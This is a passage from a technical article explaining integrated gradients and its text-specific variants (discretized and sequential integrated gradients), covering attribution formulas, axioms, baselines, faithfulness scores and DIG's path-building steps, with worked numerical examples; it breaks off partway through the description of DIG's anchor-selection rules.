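# Discretized and Sequential Integrated Gradients for Word Embeddings

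## How integrated gradients scores the words of a text

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution, that measures how much that part contributed to the output. For a film review that a classifier labels positive, "wonderful" might receive a large positive number, "slow" a negative one and "the" one close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry models.

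Integrated gradients (IG) moves in a straight line from an uninformative input, the baseline, to the real input, collecting the model's gradients along the way. With text, the points on that line are blends of word vectors that almost never match a word, and the blended sentences may mean something quite different from the original. Two later methods change the path to address these problems. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (DIG; Sanyal and Ren, 2021) bends it towards real words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (SIG; Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Both methods reuse most of the original formula, and their papers measure success with the same three scores.

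### From words to a function

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Most tokens are whole words, but some are fragments, such as the pieces of "greasiest" in one of Enguehard's example sentences. Because a language model works on numbers, a lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. In the usual version of BERT, a widely used language model, each list holds 768 numbers.

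A sentence of $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers each is therefore a matrix $x$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word (strictly a token, but the literature mostly uses "word"), and $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in that row. Everything after the lookup table is a function $F$ that maps this matrix to one number. For a sentiment classifier, this number is typically the probability of the predicted class.

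This division matters because gradients need a continuous input. $F$ returns an output for the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "bad", even though there is no halfway point between the words themselves. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_{ij}$ measures how fast $F$ changes when a single number $x_{ij}$ changes slightly, and the gradient is the collection of all these partial derivatives.

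### Why the gradient at the input can miss an important word

In a linear model, $F(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, each feature contributes its coefficient times its value. Gradient-times-input methods extend this to neural networks by replacing the coefficient with the gradient. They fail when the output saturates, meaning that it has already levelled off at the given input.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example. Let

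$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and stays flat at 1 from there on. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output goes from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only variable that could have caused the change, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and so is the attribution.

Classifiers routinely have the same problem. If a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) turns the model's internal score into a probability $p$, the slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Every word in a review full of praise can therefore have a tiny gradient because the model is already almost certain that the review is positive.

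### The formula

IG gets around saturation by also collecting gradients where the function still moves. With $x'$ for the baseline matrix, the attribution of the $j$-th number of the $i$-th word is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha .$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position on the line. At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ the real sentence, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ a matrix in which every word is halfway between the two. All words move at the same time. The integral is the average gradient over the whole line, and the factor in front is how much this number changes from the baseline to the real sentence.

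A computer replaces the integral with a Riemann sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) \approx (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} .$$

To compute the scores, integrated gradients builds $m$ blends of the input and baseline matrices, called interpolation points. It averages the gradients at these points and multiplies the result by the difference between input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

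For the saturating function with baseline 0, input 2 and $m = 5$, the interpolation points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average gradient is 0.4. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8. The exact integral gives 1, since the slope is 1 over half of the line. The estimate is 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.99 with 101. Gradient-times-input gives 0 for the same function and input.

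For text one more step remains, because the formula yields $d$ numbers for each word and a reader wants one. The usual solution, which Sanyal and Ren also follow, is to add them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x).$$

If embeddings had three dimensions instead of 768, a word with attributions of 0.30, −0.05 and 0.15 would score their sum, 0.40. Positive and negative values cancel in this sum, so a word can score near zero even when its dimensions have sizeable effects in opposite directions.

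### The axioms and Delta

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted empirical tests of attribution methods, for reasons that return below, and argued for IG from a set of axioms. The one with the most practical use is completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, which follows from the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. Then $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all $i$ and $j$ of $(x_{ij} - x'_{ij})$ times the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to its $(i, j)$ input at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. If a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.96 and the baseline 0.50, the word scores sum to exactly 0.46.

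Sensitivity has two parts. Part (a) requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement in the example above, but any complete method satisfies it. Part (b) requires that a feature receive zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. Sanyal and Ren use "Sensitivity" without a letter to mean part (b).

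Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive identical attributions if they return the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. IG satisfies this requirement because it uses only gradients of the function as a whole. DeepLIFT, another method included in the comparisons of DIG and SIG, violates it because it sends finite differences back through the network layer by layer, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general.

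The 2017 paper also claimed that IG is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) re-established uniqueness using four different sets of axioms, each of which singles out IG within a class of attribution methods. There is therefore still a principled case for how IG distributes scores, but no axiom in the original set requires the interpolation points to be inputs that the model can handle sensibly.

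Completeness holds exactly for the integral and only approximately for the Riemann sum. Delta is the name for the gap:

$$\mathrm{Delta} = \sum_i A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big).$$

In the five-step calculation above, Delta is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this gap and raise $m$ if it is too large. Sanyal and Ren report it as a percentage and choose their settings so that it averages below 5%. A small Delta shows that the sum approximates the integral well, but it isn't evidence that the path was a good one.

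### What the baseline is for

Attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. In integrated gradients, the baseline is the input that represents the cause's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the baseline should carry no signal of its own and that the model's output for it should be close to zero. For an image model, a black image usually meets both conditions.

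Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for pictures. The 2017 paper used embeddings made entirely of zeros, while acknowledging that they correspond to no valid text. It justified this choice on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents the least important word possible. It is also harder to find a baseline for which the model's output is near zero. In a two-class sentiment model, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a baseline with a probability near 0 for "positive" must have one near 1 for "negative". The attributions for a confidently negative review would then add up to almost zero. The best achievable baseline is a neutral one, with a probability of about 0.5 for each class.

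Later work mostly builds the baseline by replacing each word with one of the model's special tokens. [PAD] fills out short sentences to the length of the longest one in a batch. It has no meaning, so it is a natural stand-in for a missing word, and Sanyal and Ren describe it as the usual choice. [MASK] replaces the hidden words that BERT and similar models are trained to predict.

Enguehard prefers [MASK] as the baseline. He argues that the [PAD] embedding is untrained, so it could lie very close to some meaningful words and far from others, whereas the model has learned in training to accept [MASK] in place of any word. He admits that a trained token seems an odd choice for an uninformative baseline, and some models, including GPT-2, have no [MASK] token. By completeness, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so changing the baseline $x'$ changes their total, and in experiments it changes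 IG's results considerably.

### Three scores for faithfulness

A high score does not establish that the model relied on a word. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if the words it points to influenced the prediction. Tests of faithfulness alter the top-scored words and measure how the prediction changes.

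Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicts for the full sentence $x$, and $p(\hat y \mid x)$ its probability. The class stays fixed while the sentence changes, and each score is an average over $N$ test sentences. Log-odds replaces the top-scored words with [PAD], which gives $x^{\mathrm{rep}}$:

$$\text{Log-odds} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(\hat y_s \mid x_s^{\mathrm{rep}})}{p(\hat y_s \mid x_s)} .$$

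Lower (more negative) is better. Despite the name, the formula contains a ratio of probabilities and no odds. Comprehensiveness deletes the top-scored words, which gives a shorter sentence $x^{\mathrm{del}}$, and higher is better:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \big[\, p(\hat y_s \mid x_s) - p(\hat y_s \mid x_s^{\mathrm{del}}) \,\big].$$

Sufficiency deletes everything else and keeps only the top-scored words, $x^{\mathrm{keep}}$. If those words carry the prediction, little changes, so lower is better:

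$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \big[\, p(\hat y_s \mid x_s) - p(\hat y_s \mid x_s^{\mathrm{keep}}) \,\big].$$

Both differences follow DeYoung and colleagues, who subtract the probability for the reduced text from the probability for the original text. The appendix of the DIG paper reverses this subtraction for comprehensiveness. This must be a mistake, because the printed formula would give a negative number when deleting words lowers the probability, but the paper's tables show positive values and mark higher as better.

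"Top-scored" usually means the top 20% of words. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) used this cut-off for log-odds and for a deletion score identical to comprehensiveness. The DIG and SIG papers use it too. ERASER instead averages over five cut-offs, from 1% to 50%, when it scores methods that rank words.

Suppose a classifier reads "a slow start but the film is truly wonderful overall" and calls it positive with probability 0.96. The sentence has ten words, so the top 20% is two words, say "truly" and "wonderful". With invented but realistic probabilities, the three scores for this sentence are as follows.

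| Test | What the model receives | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | a slow start but the film is [PAD] [PAD] overall | 0.48 | log(0.48/0.96) = −0.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | a slow start but the film is overall | 0.40 | 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56 |
| Sufficiency | truly wonderful | 0.94 | 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02 |

Replacing a word keeps the sentence's length and the position of every other word, while deleting it makes the words on either side adjacent. Papers follow different conventions, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) uses padding for all three scores, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses [MASK] for its versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

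Log-odds also gives more weight to large drops in probability than comprehensiveness does. A fall from 0.99 to 0.10 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.89 and a log-odds of −2.3. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 raises comprehensiveness only to 0.98 but doubles log-odds to −4.6. A few sentences with very large drops can therefore strongly affect the average log-odds.

All three scores depend only on which words are in the top 20%. Two methods that select the same words get the same scores, whatever the size of their attributions, so completeness and Delta don't directly affect the results. The scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison. On ERASER's film reviews, random word scores reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.142 for simple gradients on the same model.

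Sundararajan and colleagues raised a deeper objection to tests of this kind in 2017. An input with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) supports this objection for text. It found that masking words one after another changes the classifier's internal representations in ways that affect automated faithfulness scores.

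A test can also favour methods that resemble it. Chen and colleagues included leave-one-out, which scores each word by how much the output changes when only that word is erased. On BERT and film-review sentences, it reached 0.464 on the deletion score, close to the 0.479 of their own more elaborate method, and it did better than their method when they removed only a few words. They suspected that the way it picks single words matched the metric. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question and offer their scores as a starting point.

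### The standard models and datasets

The DIG and SIG papers both run these tests on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. BERT is a transformer, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in the size that Chen and colleagues describe. It is first trained to fill in hidden words in large amounts of text, then trained further on a specific task. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster network trained to imitate BERT. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but changes the training procedure.

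Both papers also use the same three datasets, in which each text is labelled positive or negative. SST2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, with 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. IMDB has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, which are much longer. Rotten Tomatoes has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative review sentences. Enguehard counts about 25 words in an SST2 sentence on average, so the top 20% is usually five words. He also lists the narrow range of models and datasets as a limitation of his study, since the three models are closely related and all three datasets contain English opinions, mostly about films.

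## What the choice of path can and cannot change

Bending the path changes how integrated gradients divides credit among the words of a sentence. The total credit stays the same for every path that starts at the same baseline and ends at the same sentence.

### The total stays the same, the division changes

A path $\gamma$ gives an input matrix $\gamma(t)$ for every $t$ from 0 to 1, with the baseline at $\gamma(0) = x'$ and the sentence at $\gamma(1) = x$. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of a single number along such a path as

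$$A^{\gamma}_{ij}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_{ij}} \, \frac{d\gamma_{ij}(t)}{dt} \, dt .$$

The formula multiplies the gradient at each point on the path by the rate at which the embedding coordinate is changing there. On a straight line, that rate is always $x_{ij} - x'_{ij}$, which gives the ordinary IG formula.

The chain-rule argument for completeness works on any such path, so the scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This is the gradient theorem, also called the fundamental theorem for line integrals. The choice of path can change how that total is divided among the input dimensions. Similarly, a hiker gains the same height on every trail from a valley to a summit, but the trail determines how much of the climb happens while walking north and how much while walking east.

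The function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ shows how much the division can vary. Its partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and its partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. The output rises from 0 at $(0,0)$ to 1 at $(1,1)$.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $x_1 = x_2 = t$ | $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$ | $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$ |
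| Curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, with $x_1 = t$ | $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$ | $\int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = 2/3$ |
| $x_1$ moves first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |

If we draw these paths in a unit square, the score of $x_1$ is the area below the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. In the last row, $x_1$ scores 0 because $x_2$ is still 0 while $x_1$ changes, so the product stays at 0. The same difficulty arises with words that matter mainly in combination, such as "not" and "bad" in "not bad", because the path determines how their joint effect is divided between them.

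In all three rows, each variable moves straight from 0 to 1, and only their relative timing differs. So even if every word in a sentence moves along its own straight line, the scores will generally differ from IG's when some words are further along than others. Changing the speed of all the words together doesn't change the exact integral, because the path stays the same.

The path doesn't affect the attributions when features don't interact. If $F(x_1,x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, the gradient for $x_1$ depends only on $x_1$, and every path gives it $f_1(x_1) - f_1(x'_1)$. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) reports a consistent result for models that represent genetic variants as learned embeddings, much as language models represent words. Its path runs through the genotypes of real people in the training data.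 The paper simulates a disease caused by 30 variants and scores how well each method finds them, where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.018. With 2,000 training examples and purely additive effects, the straight line scored 0.61 and the paper's path 0.62. When the variants interacted, the straight line fell to 0.31 while the paper's path scored 0.57.

The right way to divide the change among features is harder to determine. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley–Shubik method, which moves one feature at a time and averages over all possible orders. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG attributes the whole change to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley–Shubik gives each variable 1/2 because, in each order, the variable that moves second gets the whole change. They say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

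Symmetry doesn't settle the matter either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path that treats interchangeable variables with equal values equally and yet is not always straight:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2} .$$

The path is straight when two variables have the same distance to travel, because they move together, and it bends when the distances differ. For $F = x_1x_2$ and the input $(1, 0.5)$, with the baseline at zero, this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, where IG gives 0.25 and 0.25. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, reach the same conclusion with another counterexample. They still recommend the straight line as the simplest choice unless another path is justified. For text, the proposed justification is that the straight line passes through inputs where the model's gradients are unreliable.

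The gradient theorem also requires a single connected path from baseline to input. For $F = x_1x_2$, suppose each variable is scored on its own path, moving from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1. Each variable then gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output changes by only 1. Adding interpolation points doesn't fix this. For scores computed on separate paths, Niwarthana and colleagues measured a normalised gap of 0.39 with 10 steps and 0.38 with 50, compared with 0.011 for IG with 50. Sequential integrated gradients also uses a separate path for each word.

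### Two ways to leave the data

An input is off-manifold if it lies outside the region of inputs on which the model was trained. Points on a path through text can be off-manifold in two ways. The vector for a single word may be far from that of every word in the vocabulary, as the interpolated vectors on IG's straight line usually are. Or every vector may be close to that of some word, while the words together form a sentence that nobody would write.

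If each word in the review "a slow start but the film is truly wonderful overall" moves to a neighbour in the embedding space, the result might be "an early finish though his movie are very awful whole". Each new vector belongs to a real word, but the sentence is ungrammatical and its sentiment has changed. The gradient at this point measures how the model's output changes with small changes to the new sentence, which may have little to do with the original review.

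Sanyal and Ren believe that the choice of interpolation points should take the meaning of the whole sentence into account, but concede that DIG's search for real words does not strongly enforce this. Enguehard bases his argument for SIG on this weakness. Niwarthana and colleagues raise the same objection in genetics, where DIG can produce a genotype that no person carries, even though each variant in it is plausible. In their simulation with interacting variants, DIG scored 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the straight line and 0.57 for the path through real genotypes. In that setting, it therefore seems to matter both that each variant is plausible and that the whole combination is, but the same may not be true of sentences.

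To measure how far a path strays from real words, Sanyal and Ren introduced the word-approximation error (WAE). Let $w^1, \dots, w^m$ be the interpolation points for one word and $V$ the set of all word embeddings in the vocabulary. Then

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{v \in V} \mathrm{dist}(w^k, v) .$$

The WAE of a word is the average distance from each point to its nearest real word, and the WAE of a sentence is the average WAE of its words.

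Suppose a two-dimensional embedding space has only three entries: [PAD] at $(0,0)$, "good" at $(4,0)$ and "fine" at $(2,1)$. A straight line from [PAD] to "good" in four steps visits $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(4,0)$. The distances from these points to their nearest entries are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average to a WAE of 0.75. A path that jumps from [PAD] to "fine" and then to "good" has a WAE of 0.

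WAE is computed for each word separately, so it does not detect strange sentences. A path made up only of real words scores a perfect 0 even if it passes through "the the the the". WAE also covers only the points where gradients are computed, not the gaps between them. In the jump via "fine", only two such points represent the whole route. Finally, WAE depends on the embeddings and the path but not on what the model does with them, so a low WAE is a reason to hope for sensible gradients but does not show that the model produces them.

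### How credit can be wrong when the total is right

Suppose a model has two inputs, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1). The training data contain all four combinations, and on each of them the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. Among the many functions that fit these data perfectly is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 12\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2 .$$

The last term is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so it never shows up on real inputs. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, however, it changes both gradients:

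$$A_1 = \int_0^1 \big[1 + 12(1-2t)t\big]\,dt = -1, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 \big[1 + 12\,t(1-t)\big]\,dt = 3 .$$

The scores add up to 2, as completeness requires, and Delta is zero. Yet on every real input, each variable adds 1. A path that changes one variable at a time, through $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, gives each variable a score of 1.

This is the strongest argument for a path through real inputs. A language model's training data also contain only real embeddings, so they don't directly constrain its output between them. Two models could agree on every possible sentence and still receive different IG scores. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to networks that agree on every input matrix, including all the blends. Niwarthana and colleagues similarly point out that networks that agree on all genotypes but use different embeddings can receive different attributions.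 The argument is weaker if the points along the path are themselves unnatural. If the training data had lacked $(1,0)$, nothing would have fixed the output there, and a path through it would have been no safer than the straight line.

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) found a similar distortion in a network trained on the half-moons problem, which is to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. The network's output was nearly flat within each group and steep at the boundary between them, so points well inside the same crescent had almost the same output and total attribution. For some of these points, however, the straight line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep region, and IG gave them a large positive score for one coordinate and a large negative score for the other.

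Salek and Enguehard propose to rule out such cases with an axiom that they call No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

In the example with the hidden term, the absolute scores add up to 4 while the output changes by 2, so the straight line violates the axiom. But the axiom is too strict for general use. For the linear model $F = 2x_1 - x_2$, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives scores of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. This contradicts the paper's theorem that the axiom holds whenever the path is a geodesic (the shortest path when length is measured by how much the output changes along it). Words in a text can also have opposing effects, as in a review that calls a film slow but wonderful. Large cancelling scores are therefore a reason to look more closely at the path, but they don't prove that anything is wrong.

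Delta measures only numerical error, so it misses these mistakes. For a straight segment of length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, Niwarthana and colleagues give the standard bound on the error of the Riemann sum:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{L\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2m},$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is a distance in the embedding space (unrelated to the completeness gap) and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change along the segment. The bound gets smaller with more steps or a smoother model. Whether the points resemble real data doesn't enter into it.

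Their measurements on a Parkinson's disease model, with data from 217 people, show this difference. With 50 steps, the completeness gap was 0.011 for the straight line and 0.008 for the path through real genotypes, so both easily passed the check. But the average size of the gradient was 2.81 on the straight line and 1.12 on the other path, and its variance from step to step was 0.87 on the straight line and 0.09 on the other path. The two rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41 and shared 38% of their top 100. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models, large gradients near an all-zero baseline dominate the integral.

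Sanyal and Ren's own results also show large reductions in Delta with little or no improvement in log-odds. For IG on DistilBERT and SST2, raising the number of steps from 10 to 300 cut Delta from 8.1% to 0.7%, while log-odds worsened slightly, from −0.984 to −0.940. For DIG, increasing the number of neighbouring words the search considers from 10 to 500 cut Delta from 21.4% to 4.9%, but log-odds was practically identical, at −1.258 and −1.259.

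### Whether the path must be monotonic

On a monotonic path, every coordinate moves only from its baseline value towards its input value. A coordinate that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 may pause at 0.5, but it may not overshoot to 0.9 or turn back. Sanyal and Ren impose this condition on DIG, whose attributions they compute as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i} \,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big),$$

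where $i$ stands for one coordinate and $k$ for the position on the path. They consider monotonicity essential because, in their view, a Riemann sum requires it.

Enguehard disputes this. The Riemann–Stieltjes integral, a generalisation of the ordinary one, allows the coordinate to move back and forth as long as the time variable $t$ runs forwards. When a coordinate turns back, its step enters the sum as a negative number. Sanyal and Ren's formula already does this, since it multiplies each gradient by a signed difference. Enguehard is therefore right that the approximation works on paths that aren't monotonic.

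He also cites *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) for the claim that implementation invariance, completeness and sensitivity still hold. This is true of only one of the two sensitivity axioms. The paper shows that monotonic and non-monotonic paths both satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and Sensitivity(b), the rule that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero. Linearity also holds, so the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. This can fail when the path isn't monotonic.

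A path can give a score to a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input. Suppose $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, the input is $(1,0)$, and the path goes through $(0,1)$ and then $(1,1)$. While $x_1$ changes, $x_2$ is 1 and the output stays at 0, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0. The output rises to 1 only when $x_2$ returns to 0, so $x_2$ gets the full score of 1. With text, a path of this kind could give a score to a token that the baseline leaves in place, such as the start and end markers that Sundararajan and colleagues kept in the baseline for their translation network.

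Niwarthana and colleagues had the same problem, because a path through other people's genotypes can change a variant and then change it back. They now use only genotypes that match the baseline and the input at every variant where those two agree.

Lundstrom and colleagues identify another property that non-monotonic paths can lose, which they call non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output, no feature should get a negative score. Monotonic paths guarantee this because each feature's gradients and steps never have opposite signs, so their products are never negative. On the same detour, the scores for $F = x_1x_2$ are 1 and −1, which violates the property. Such scores can be arbitrarily large. A path that circles the unit square clockwise $n$ times and then goes straight from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$. After 100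 laps the scores are 100.5 and −99.5, and their sum is still 1.

Non-decreasing positivity also fixes one of the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims. That paper said that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues interpret this as a claim about monotonic paths and averages over them, and refute it with a counterexample that uses a non-monotonic path. By adding non-decreasing positivity to the axioms, they prove uniqueness for models with continuous gradients and, under further conditions, for networks with ReLU. This justifies monotonicity, but for a different reason from the one Sanyal and Ren gave.

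Monotonicity also has the drawback of keeping the path away from real words. In the example above, [PAD] and "good" both have a second coordinate of 0, so no monotonic path between them can visit "fine" at $(2,1)$. In BERT's embedding space, a word would have to lie within the permitted range in all 768 coordinates. Even with an independent 90% chance in each, its chance of meeting all 768 conditions would be below $10^{-35}$. Real coordinates aren't independent, but a word that meets every condition must be extremely rare. Sanyal and Ren note that without the constraint they could use vocabulary words themselves as interpolation points and reduce WAE to zero. With it, they have to pick a real word and then shift the coordinates that fall outside the permitted range.

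## How discretized integrated gradients builds a path through real words

Discretized integrated gradients (DIG) builds a separate path for each word, starting at the word's embedding and working back to the baseline. At each step it picks a nearby vocabulary word, the anchor, and adjusts its embedding to keep the path monotonic. The adjusted embedding becomes the next interpolation point. Enguehard describes DIG as replacing a continuous straight path with a discretized one. The name can mislead, because DIG's points are not themselves words, and IG is also computed at separate points, though these lie on a straight line rather than near words.

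### From a path to scores

After building the path, DIG computes the scores with the sum from the previous section, which multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next point. Unlike IG's steps, DIG's differ in length, so a gradient before a long step gets more weight than one before a short step.

Sanyal and Ren's printed formula sums over all $m$ points, from the baseline to the sentence, so its last term would require a point beyond the sentence. The DIG code in Enguehard's software library tint (short for Time Interpret) sets this last step to zero. The sum then includes the gradient at the baseline but not the one at the sentence, the reverse of the IG formula given earlier. The difference is negligible when the steps are short, but DIG's steps can be long.

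Everything distinctive about DIG is in the path builder, and the scoring code works with any sequence of points. Time Interpret creates the monotonic path in a separate function. In Inseq, another software library, the module *gradient attribution* (2021) loads a path builder from the vocabulary's embeddings before it computes any scores.

### The graph of neighbours

Before DIG explains any sentence, it finds the $K$ nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary by embedding distance. This gives a graph that links each word to $K$ others. In Sanyal and Ren's released code, the user builds this graph for a given model and dataset by running a script before the main program.

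For their main results with DistilBERT on SST2, Sanyal and Ren use 500 neighbours and 30 interpolation points. DistilBERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so each step searches less than 2% of it for an anchor. Sanyal and Ren suggest that words in the neighbourhood are closer in meaning to the original word, which should make the altered sentences more coherent.

The neighbourhood must exclude the word itself. A word needs no changes to fit between itself and the baseline, so either of the paper's search rules would select it every time and the path would never move past it.

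### From an anchor to an interpolation point

The AnchorSearch step picks the anchor, and the Monotonize step shifts the anchor's coordinates. Monotonize is easier to explain first because one version of AnchorSearch uses it.

Let $w$ be the embedding of the current word, $w'$ the baseline embedding and $a$ the anchor. The monotonic dimensions of $a$ are the coordinates in which it lies between the other two:

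$$M_a = \{\, j : w'_j \le a_j \le w_j \ \text{ or }\ w'_j \ge a_j \ge w_j \,\}.$$

Monotonize keeps the anchor's value in these dimensions. In all the others, it discards the anchor's value and moves the current word a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the baseline. The new point $c$ is therefore

$$c_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } j \in M_a, \\[4pt] w_j - \tfrac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

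Suppose the embeddings have three dimensions, the current word is $(0.9, 0.2, -0.5)$, the baseline is zero, the anchor is $(0.6, 0.5, -0.1)$ and $m = 10$.

| Coordinate | Current word | Baseline | Anchor | Is the anchor in range? | New point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | No, it is above 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | Yes | −0.1 |

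The new point is $(0.6, 0.18, -0.1)$. It differs from the anchor, which is a real word, only in the second coordinate, so the distance between them is $0.5 - 0.18 = 0.32$. The current word is 0.58 away from the anchor.

Sanyal and Ren call this change to the anchor optimal, but it doesn't give the closest permitted point, which is $(0.6, 0.2, -0.1)$, at a distance of 0.30. The extra movement is useful because a coordinate that stayed at 0.2 would get no closer to the baseline. The rule adds more unnecessary movement when the anchor lies on the far side of the baseline. If the anchor's second coordinate were −0.3, Monotonize would still set it to 0.18, a change of 0.48, although the permitted value 0 is only 0.3 away.

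With 768 dimensions, many coordinates are likely to need this treatment. If a close neighbour differs from the current word by a small random amount in each coordinate, each difference is equally likely to be toward the baseline or away from it, so only about half of the neighbour's coordinates are in range. The new point takes about 384 coordinates from the anchor and keeps the rest close to the current word. It is a mixture of two words, as IG's points are mixtures of a word and the baseline. Real embeddings are less random, and AnchorSearch looks for neighbours that fit better than average, but the calculation shows why a DIG path runs near real words rather than through them.

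### Two ways to choose the anchor

Sanyal and Ren propose two rules for AnchorSearch. Greedy applies Monotonize to every neighbour and selects the one closest to its adjusted version. MaxCount selects the neighbour with the most monotonic dimensions. The two rules can select different neighbours, as they do for these three candidates, with the same current word, baseline and $m$ as before.

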